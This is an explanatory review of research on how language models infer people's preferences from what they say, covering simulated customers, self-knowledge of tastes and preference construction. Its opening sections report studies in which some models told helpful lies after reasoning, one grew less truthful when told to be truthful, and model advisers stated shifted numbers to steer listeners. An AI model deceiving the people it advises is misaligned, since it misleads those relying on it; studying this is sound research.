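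Reasoning before answering raised λ in most of the models, and the evidence for this was extremely strong in four of them. Most models also told more lies after reasoning, and far more of those lies were helpful. By the mixed speaker's formula, lying is the better choice in this task only when λ is above about 0.8. Both Llamas and Mixtral Instruct reached that level after reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth and were generally helpful.

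In the second experiment, people answered with a slider, but the models could output only yes or no, so Liu and colleagues used the share of yes answers over repeated runs. This share isn't quite equivalent to a slider rating, because a model that outputs yes half the time may just be inconsistent, rather than unsure like a person who leaves the slider in the middle.

Most of the models didn't adjust to instructions about truth or usefulness the way people had, and Mixtral Instruct became less truthful when told to be truthful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did adjust when they reasoned first, but they favored truth more than people did. GPT-4 Turbo had to be told to care only about usefulness before it was about as willing to say false things as people given neutral instructions.

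A third experiment used the same game with houses and restaurant meals, and the GPT models favoured truth even more. Liu and colleagues write that GPT-4 Turbo behaved more like people in this setting, but the human answers came from the mushroom task, so it isn't clear how people would advise someone choosing a house or a meal.

### Later models

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models from about a year later, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, on a politeness task that psychologists had given to people. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted. The speaker picks one of eight answers, such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted an RSA speaker model that weighs being informative, being kind and how the speaker comes across to the listener.

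One parameter describes the balance between being informative and being kind that a speaker wants to project, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). For people, it was 0.49 when they were trying to be informative and 0.37 when they were trying to be kind. Prompting the models with the same two goals also shifted their values in a consistent direction, but much more sharply. The models rated cakes on a different scale from the human participants, so small numerical differences are not meaningful, but the difference in scale doesn't obviously explain why the models were more sensitive to their instructions. A language model prompted to play a blunt or polite customer may therefore exaggerate the role.

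*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models as advisers who know a number and want the listener to act as if it were somewhat higher. Economic theory predicts that such an adviser will be deliberately vague, for example by naming a range. Over 39,569 calls, the models instead tended to state the number they wanted the listener to act on, such as 7 when the true number was 5. A literal listener is always misled by this, but a pragmatic listener who knows the adviser wants to add 2 can subtract it and recover the true number.

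When the prompt gave the number of ranges that theory calls for, the reasoning models could work out the vague strategy exactly. Using it made the adviser worse off in 29 of 32 conditions, so the game doesn't show what these models would do if vagueness helped the adviser. Neither this study nor Murthy and colleagues' repeats the mushroom game, and we don't know whether current models would still refuse to tell a tourist something false but useful.

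### Why researchers simulate the customer

The best reason to use a language model as the speaker is that the experimenter gets free text and knows the exact preferences behind it. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B receives numerical values for university courses, including which ones are worth more in combination, and writes a paragraph as a student without giving the exact numbers. Lin and colleagues had to pair up crowdworkers to get 2,568 messages with known preference weights. A simulator can write that many in an afternoon, including messages from simulated customers whose tastes are so rare that a researcher might never recruit a real one.

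There is also a practical argument for simulating users. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a dialogue system released to real users without extensive training may fail, even on a platform with millions of them. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) notes that a simulator used for training need not meet the same standard as one used for testing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulator affects the way the trained assistant works with people.

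The third attraction is control, though its benefits and drawbacks are hard to separate. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel assistants, calls its simulated user a "scalable, controllable substitute" for people. Fixed rules decide when the user reveals each preference, and a second model call checks every reply against the script and the conversation so far, triggering up to five new attempts if the reply doesn't fit. *CUPID* (2025) arranges its conversations so that the user hints at every aspect of a preference at least once. The simulated user in *Asking Clarifying Questions* looks up each answer in a written profile and says "I don't know" if it isn't there.

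All of this makes the experiments cleaner, but it also removes much of what makes listening difficult. Real customers leave things out and contradict themselves. The woman ordering lunch may never mention that she can't stand coriander, and no rule requires her to do so before the conversation ends.

Putting weights in a prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model acts on them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies in language models' judgements about what someone would prefer, which depended on how the researchers asked the question. If no single reward function fits a simulated customer's answers, any reward function used as the answer key is wrong for at least some of them. The paper advises checking such judgements against real people where possible, and notes that a perfectly consistent model could still be wrong about what people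 prefer.

### Simulated and real customers on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these checks. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, then gave the same written goals to 31 simulators. The assistant was the same throughout, so any difference in its success came from the customers.

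The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to supply details such as order numbers before the assistant asked for them. This matters a lot for testing listener models, because a listener that receives everything in the first message never has to infer what the customer left unsaid.

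Tests with simulated users can also underestimate how well an assistant does with people. This happened with the four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate users, though Zhou and colleagues attributed it to the models' poor understanding of their instructions.

They also scored every simulator from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembled people overall. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. A prompt that described how real customers talk made one simulator more lifelike in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. Among the general-purpose models in the main comparison, more capable ones didn't reliably resemble people more. Those models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

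The tasks described goals in words and gave no weights on features, so the study couldn't measure how far a listener's estimates of those weights would shift. The human participants were also role-playing, and someone who has really missed a flight may be even less patient.

Qiu and colleagues' test is closer to reward inference, though it uses choices rather than words. They first tested their ideal listener on simulated customers who never made a mistake. They then asked 500 people to state their preferences about flights and choose one flight from each of five sets of three. The listener was substantially less accurate with these people than with the simulated customers. People's choices matched their own stated preferences only 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

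The ideal listener fails here because it permanently rules out any reward function that conflicts with a choice. If each choice had an independent 60% chance of matching the person's stated preferences, the listener would rule out those preferences for 92% of people within five rounds.

The simulation had also made another listener look worse than it was. Untrained Gemma scored 37% with simulated customers whose preferences the researchers had spread evenly across all possibilities. It scored around 60% when the simulated customers had preferences that real people had reported, because most people like cheap flights and Gemma already tended to guess that customers did.

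*PRISM-X* (2026) is designed to distinguish errors in what a simulator says from errors in how it judges the results. GPT-4o stands in for each human participant under two conditions. In the first, it reads the person's conversations with four assistants and ranks them. In the second, it holds its own conversations before ranking. If only the second ranking differs from the person's, the problem is in what the simulator says.

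### When speaker and listener share assumptions

A simulator that differs from people distorts test results most when the listener being tested makes the same mistakes. Suppose the weight a customer places on spice is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A language model playing the customer says "I love spicy food" 90% of the time if the weight is 2, and "I like spicy food" 90% of the time if it is 1. The listener uses the same language model as its speaker model, so after "love" it assigns a 90% probability to a weight of 2.

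Suppose real people choose between these words mostly out of habit, so that 60% of those with weight 2 say "love", compared with 40% of those with weight 1. A rival listener model ignores words and infers the weight from one choice the customer makes from a menu. It is right 75% of the time for both simulated and real customers.

| Share of correct guesses | Simulated customers | Real customers |
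|---|---|---|
| Listener that uses words | 90% | 60% |
| Listener that uses one choice | 75% | 75% |

The simulation overstates the first listener's accuracy by 30 points and ranks the wrong listener first. Comparing this listener's confidence with its accuracy in simulation wouldn't reveal the problem, because both are 90% with simulated customers. With real customers, its confidence is still 90% but its accuracy is only 60%. If it gets six out of ten weights right, guessing at 50% on each would give the ten true weights 18 times the probability that this listener gives them.

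The reason is general. For any listener that uses Bayes' rule,

average ln L₁(w | u) = −(uncertainty an ideal listener would still have) − (penalty for a wrong speaker model)

The penalty is the average KL divergence between the ideal listener's beliefs and this listener's. It is zero when the utterances come from the speaker model that the listener assumes, however real people speak. The test then measures only how much the simulated speaker's utterances reveal about what it wants. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* comes close to this case, because a prompted language model writes the human side of its conversations and a language model also scores them.

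Abi Nader and colleagues found a milder form of the problem because they went on to test people. Their simulated drivers made remarks about traffic cones, ranging from "Steer clear of the cone" to "Be careful." In the most complex road scene, a version of the system that updated its weights from language alone had an error of 0.202, while the full version, which also used the nudges, had an error of 0.206. The nudges did not reduce the error in this test, although the language-only version did have a description of them in its prompt.

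The researchers then showed 15 non-experts how the car should drive and asked them to correct it by speaking and steering. This time the full version had a significantly lower error than the language-only one (p = 0.015). The simulated remarks had closely matched the system's features, but people said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any single feature. The simulated speaker and listener were both built on the assumption that people talk in terms of the listener's features.

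Fifteen people is a small sample. In an earlier pilot with 12 experts, the two versions did about equally well, as they had in the simulation. That may be because experts know what the system can understand, or because they were guiding a robot arm instead of a car.

Using a different language model for the speaker helps less than one might hope. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six models from four families predict how people in 12 countries would answer 60 survey questions, and the models shared 58% of their error variance. The study tested survey answers rather than descriptions of tastes, but there is no obvious reason to expect independent habits of speech from models trained on much the same text.

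Zerhoudi also found that 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so that part cancelled out when comparing one country with another. Errors may not cancel when comparing listeners, because the simulator can inflate one listener's score more than the other's. In the spice example, the simulator's habit with "love" and "like" helps only the listener that uses words.

A modest amount of human data can reduce some of these problems. Zerhoudi used people's answers from seven countries to estimate the models' shared bias, subtracted it from the predictions for the other five, and cut the average error from 0.194 to 0.129. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for a broad comparison of assistants, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

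Qiu and colleagues deliberately broke the listener's assumptions by making their simulated customers choose the wrong flight some of the time. At noise rates between 10% and 60%, a language model trained to imitate the ideal listener performed better than the ideal listener itself. The trained models also outperformed the ideal listener with the 500 real people.

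## Tests against people's own preferences

The experimenters gave the customers in FlightPref their weights, and the mushroom guides could look theirs up in a table. Their messages show how well a listener model can decode what a well-informed speaker says. An assistant that orders someone's lunch has a harder job, because the person has to work out what they like before they can say it, and they may get it wrong.

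### What an assigned reward function leaves out

The speaker formula S₁(u | w) assumes that the speaker knows w. With real tastes there is a step in between. If w stands for the weights behind a person's choices and v for the weights she believes she has, the probability that she says u is

P(u | w) = Σᵥ S₁(u | v) · P(v | w)

S₁(u | v) describes how a speaker puts her beliefs about her own preferences, v, into words, and P(v | w) describes how accurately those beliefs reflect her actual preferences, w. When an experiment assigns people a reward function, v equals w unless they misremember it, so the experiment only tests how people express weights they know. Even a listener that inverts S₁ perfectly recovers only v, what the speaker thinks she likes.

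Assigned weights, like those given to FlightPref customers, also cover every feature, whereas a real traveller may never have considered whether a long stopover is worse than an early start. If an assistant asks her, she may make up an answer on the spot.

People playing a role in an experiment can win or lose points, but they aren't embarrassed by the preferences they were assigned, because what they say reveals nothing about them. Embarrassment can change how people describe their own preferences. A woman who wants the cheapest lunch may tell her assistant that she likes simple food, and a man on a diet may describe how he would like to eat instead of how he does.

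### Checks without an answer key

When a person's true preferences aren't known, researchers can test whether the inferred preferences predict choices she makes later. They can also fit weights to her choices and compare them with the weights she states, or show her the inferred preferences and ask whether they are right. Repeating the questions shows how consistent she is, and her consistency limits how well any listener model could predict her choices.

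These checks can disagree. Suppose the woman tells her assistant "I love spicy food, and I don't care what it costs", and believes it. But her actual choices follow a softmax with β = 1 and weights of 1 for spicy and 2 for cheap. The assistant must predict which of two dishes she will order, and four kinds of pair are equally common. The table shows how often each prediction method is right.

| | Spicy, expensive or mild, cheap | Spicy, cheap or mild, expensive | Only spice differs | Only price differs | Average |
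|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take her at her word | 27% | 95% | 73% | 50% | 61% |
| Repeat her earlier answer | 61% | 91% | 61% | 79% | 73% |
| Always pick the cheaper dish | 73% | 95% | 50% | 88% | 77% |
| Know the weights behind her choices | 73% | 95% | 73% | 88% | 82% |

An assistant that takes her at her word has interpreted her correctly, and it would pass an experiment with assigned preferences. In this case, it does much worse than an assistant that ignores her and always picks the cheaper dish. Fitting weights to a long record of her choices would reveal the error, but asking for her approval wouldn't, because she believes that she loves spice and doesn't care about price.

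If she answered the same questions again, her new answers would match the old ones 73% of the time. It is tempting to treat this figure as the ceiling for any listener, but the best possible accuracy is 82%. Both sets of her answers contain noise, and a listener that knows her weights adds none of its own. For questions with two options and a repeat agreement of r,

r ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

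as long as she has forgotten her first answers and her tastes haven't changed. The lower limit applies if she is certain about some pairs and tosses a coin for the rest, and the upper limit if she is equally consistent on all of them. In the example, the limits are 73% and 84%.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports that, on 68 real survey questions, people's repeated answers had an average accuracy of 82% and a language model's predictions had 76%. If all the questions had two options, the best possible accuracy would be between 82% and 90%, and the model would be 6 to 14 points short of it. The model also tended to do worse on questions that people answered inconsistently (rank correlation 0.64). A listener can therefore get a low score because people have no settled view on the test questions.

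### Whether people can state their weights

How much the gap between v and w matters depends on how well people know themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave a pessimistic answer in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it.

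In another study, by Nisbett and Bellows, participants judged a person and then reported how much various factors had influenced them. For likability, sympathy and flexibility, these reports had almost nothing to do with the real effects (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11). For intelligence the correlation was 0.94, but observers who had only a general description of the factors did just as well, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements with general theories about what influences judgements. They proposed that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. (Critics later objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis found that the participants did have some insight.)

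That standard is also useful for testing listener models. If a stranger could have written the woman's description of her tastes, it gives a listener model no information beyond a sensible prior.

The stocking study is less relevant to statements like "I like spicy food" than it may seem. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for influences that people would miss, and they accept that people know their own evaluations better than observers do. The woman may not realise that she chose the curry because it was last on the menu, but she can still be right that she likes spicy food.

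Research on stated weights was also the main exception to Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism. Several studies had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how heavily they weighed each piece of information, then compared the answers with weights fitted to their judgements. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed these studies in 1971 and emphasised the serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that nearly all the studies found some agreement, which they attributed to professional training.

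Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, made the same comparison with ordinary people. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, with a table listing nine attributes of each option. They then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers fitted weights to each participant's choices and correlated them with that person's ratings. They also showed the choices to observers and paid them for accurately estimating the chooser's weights.

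| Average correlation with the fitted weights | Homes, fixed set of choices | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choosers' own ratings | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' estimates | 0.63 | – | 0.32 |

The choosers passed Nisbett and Wilson's test by a clear margin. They also did much better than experts expected. The researchers described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80.

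Converting these correlations roughly, an assistant using the choosers' stated weights would pick the same option as one using the fitted weights in about 80% of pairs of homes and 69% of pairs of films. For the observers, the figures are about 72% and 60%. These estimates assume that the attributes of new options vary independently and that the weights average zero. An assistant with a record of 100 choices could fit the weights itself and wouldn't need to ask, but few assistants have that record for a new user, so a stated weight that is roughly right is useful.

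The conditions favoured accurate reports, though. The tables named every attribute, the researchers told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing, and participants gave their ratings straight after the choices. The woman ordering lunch, by contrast, describes her tastes before she has seen the menu, and the menu doesn't list how spicy each dish is. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report and may be more common in low-stakes choices than in real ones.

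The accuracy of people's self-descriptions also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had. A listener therefore can't tell whose self-descriptions to trust by asking people how much insight they have.

Results for food look much worse. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 food choices and rank nine attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that mattered most in their choices, compared with the 11% expected from random ranking. But 27 choices are very few for estimating nine weights, and Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100. Some of the mismatch must come from errors in the fitted weights, and measuring how much would require a longer series of choices. The 60% match between stated preferences and choices in Qiu and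 colleagues' flight study doesn't depend on fitted weights, but poor self-knowledge and inconsistent choosing can both lower it, and only having people repeat the same choices could separate the two.

### Systems that ask

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of a complete system. GPT-4 questioned some of the 388 participants for up to five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Others wrote a description of their preferences, and some in the article task labelled examples. Each participant then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had said earlier. The score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer.

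GPT-4's predictions were better when the model had asked the person questions than when it knew nothing about them, though for email addresses the improvement was significant only when the questions were about concrete examples. In six out of ten comparisons, predictions based on the answers were also better than those based on written descriptions. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing descriptions.

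For email addresses, the written descriptions made the predictions slightly worse. One participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in .edu. A listener that applied this rule correctly would still have rejected that address. Asking "should we accept user@domain.edu?" would have revealed the exception, because people often recognise what they want in a particular case before they can state the rule.

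A longer conversation doesn't necessarily help. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour. It asked ten questions covering different areas of psychology, then three to five more based on the answers. Participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas between conflicting values, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

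| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| Summary of the interview | 38.8% |
| Other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

The interviews gave GPT-5 almost no help in predicting people's answers to the dilemmas. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about three points over knowing nothing about the person. To find out why, the researchers had another model search the transcripts for evidence that could have prevented each error. In 85% of cases, it found none that distinguished the person's answer from the alternatives, so a better language model would have had little more evidence to use. The same transcripts did help GPT-5 identify personality types, raising the share of participants whose type was among its two guesses from 33% to 54%.

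The most likely reason for the different outcomes is how closely the questions matched the test. Li and colleagues asked people about stealing bread and then tested them on the same topic, while Su and colleagues asked about people's lives and tested them on unrelated dilemmas. An assistant that knows the woman is conscientious and sociable still can't tell whether she wants the curry. The studies also differed in their models, scoring and number of possible answers, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

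The last row of the table is a baseline that every study of this kind needs, because a system may predict people well from what most of them like. *PRISM-X* includes this control. It brought back 530 people who had rated language models in an earlier study and had them talk to four versions of a model. One version was trained further on everybody's ratings, and another used each person's own. If people prefer the version that used their own ratings, the researchers can attribute the difference to individual tastes. Participants also estimated how likely each version was to have information about their preferences, so the researchers can tell whether a version seems personal without being better liked.

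### When people approve of the wrong profile

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) reversed the direction of communication. Their system infers a person's preferences from their choices, describes those preferences to them in words, and lets them correct the description. The researchers tested it on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449.

The system starts from a numerical representation of each option with 4,096 features, far too many to learn from 20 choices. A language model lists reasons why someone might choose one option over another and condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth or action intensity for films. After each choice, some participants saw the three dimensions that the choice seemed to say most about. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change its level on a five-point scale from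 "skip" to "love". The system then chose the weights w that minimised

−ln P(choices | w) + (λ/2) · |w|² + (μ/2) · |w − w̄|²

Here w̄ holds the preferences that the participant confirmed or edited, and μ sets how strongly they pull the estimate away from the one based on choices alone. A removed inference counts as 0. If emotional depth came up four times, and the participant confirmed values of 0.6 and 0.4 and removed the other two, its entry in w̄ would be (0.6 + 0.4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25 before rescaling.

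The named dimensions predicted choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. Random directions are an easy baseline. For films, the ten directions along which the options varied most did about as well as the named dimensions. The next table shows what people's corrections added to the named dimensions. The profile score is positive when people preferred the profile that used their corrections.

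| | Change in accuracy | Preference for the corrected profile |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, confirm or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films, change the level | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

With films, people clearly preferred the profile based on confirming and removing inferences, although it predicted their choices no better. They also rated its prediction for a new pair of films more highly. In the lunch example, a mistaken self-image was enough to produce this result. People may also like a profile because they recognise their own corrections in it.

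The comparison is imperfect because people judged profiles produced during the session, while the accuracy figures come from settings that the researchers tuned afterwards. Even so, people's approval of a profile is a poor measure of how well it predicts their choices. If Wojtowicz and colleagues had only asked people what they thought of the profiles, they would have concluded that corrections helped more with films than with dilemmas.

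The corrections helped most after only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as more came in. Words therefore seem to help most early on when people have their own preferences, as they did when Lin and colleagues assigned preferences. This is encouraging for assistants that have to start without any record of someone's choices.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 take transcripts as input, and the film system treats corrections as evidence about the weights. None of these systems infers preferences by modeling why people choose their words. The studies show that people's words can improve predictions of their choices, but they don't test whether a pragmatic listener would infer more from those words than a literal one.

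### Preferences that form when someone asks

All of this assumes that there is a w to find. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, especially when a decision is important, complex or unfamiliar. He thinks the evidence fits this view better than the view that people report preferences they already have, whether accurately or as best they can.

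People's preferences change with the way a researcher asks for them. At a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers two bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the riskier one. People seem to start from the amount they could win when they set a price, and to pay more attention to the odds when they choose.

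The same thing happens without gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose that programme. A listener that learned people's weights from the filled-in numbers would predict their choices badly, even if everyone had answered honestly. This can't happen with an assigned reward function, because its weights stay the same however anyone asks about them.

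The economists Grether and Plott designed an experiment to rule out 13 objections to these reversals and still found them. Researchers later eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. That suggests an assistant is more likely to find stable preferences about lunch, which people choose every day, than about surgery.

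In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Simonson accepts that people construct some preferences. But he attributes much of the evidence for construction to people's trouble judging absolute values and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparison is available. A shopper may not know whether a "medium" pillow will suit her, yet sleep badly on a hard one every night. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, summarises his further complaint that researchers overstated construction by using methods likely to produce it. Another response, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), finds his idea of "inherent" preferences unclear and argues that constructed preferences can still be stable. For example, a person may construct the same preference each time she chooses.

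The newer experiments suggest that people's preferences have at least some stability. In the home and film studies, a single set of weights described most people's 100 choices reasonably well, and 20 choices were enough to predict their other choices from the same session. But stability within one session and one kind of question is compatible with what Slovic describes, since his gamblers might have repeated their choices and their prices perfectly while the choices still contradicted the prices.

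If preferences are stable, a true w exists, as in the mushroom game, and recovery can be measured by how close a listener gets to it. If preferences depend on how someone asks, a person has one set of weights for choosing, another for pricing and perhaps another for describing. A listener can still recover the set that matters for its task, provided its designers test it on the kind of decision it will make. An assistant that orders lunch should predict what the woman would order, and whether it can also predict what she would pay for a curry is a separate question.

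When a conversation creates a preference, there is no earlier preference to recover. Slovic quotes advice that designers of environmental surveys should work as architects, building a defensible set of values, rather than as archaeologists, uncovering one. By that standard, a person's considered approval counts for more than it does in a test of prediction. Someone who edits her film profile and then decides to watch more serious films hasn't necessarily made a mistake about herself.

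This possibility also complicates tests that use later choices, because a system could predict people well by influencing them. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing people whom GPT-4 had questioned with people who had only written a description. Similar shares of both groups answered yes to each test question. That rules out a general push in one direction, but the shares would also have stayed the same if the conversation had moved as many people towards yes as towards no. A stronger test would have each person make some choices before the conversation and some after it, with a control group that talks about something else. If the system's estimate fits the later choices better than the earlier ones, and the control group shows no such difference, the conversation has probably changed what people want.
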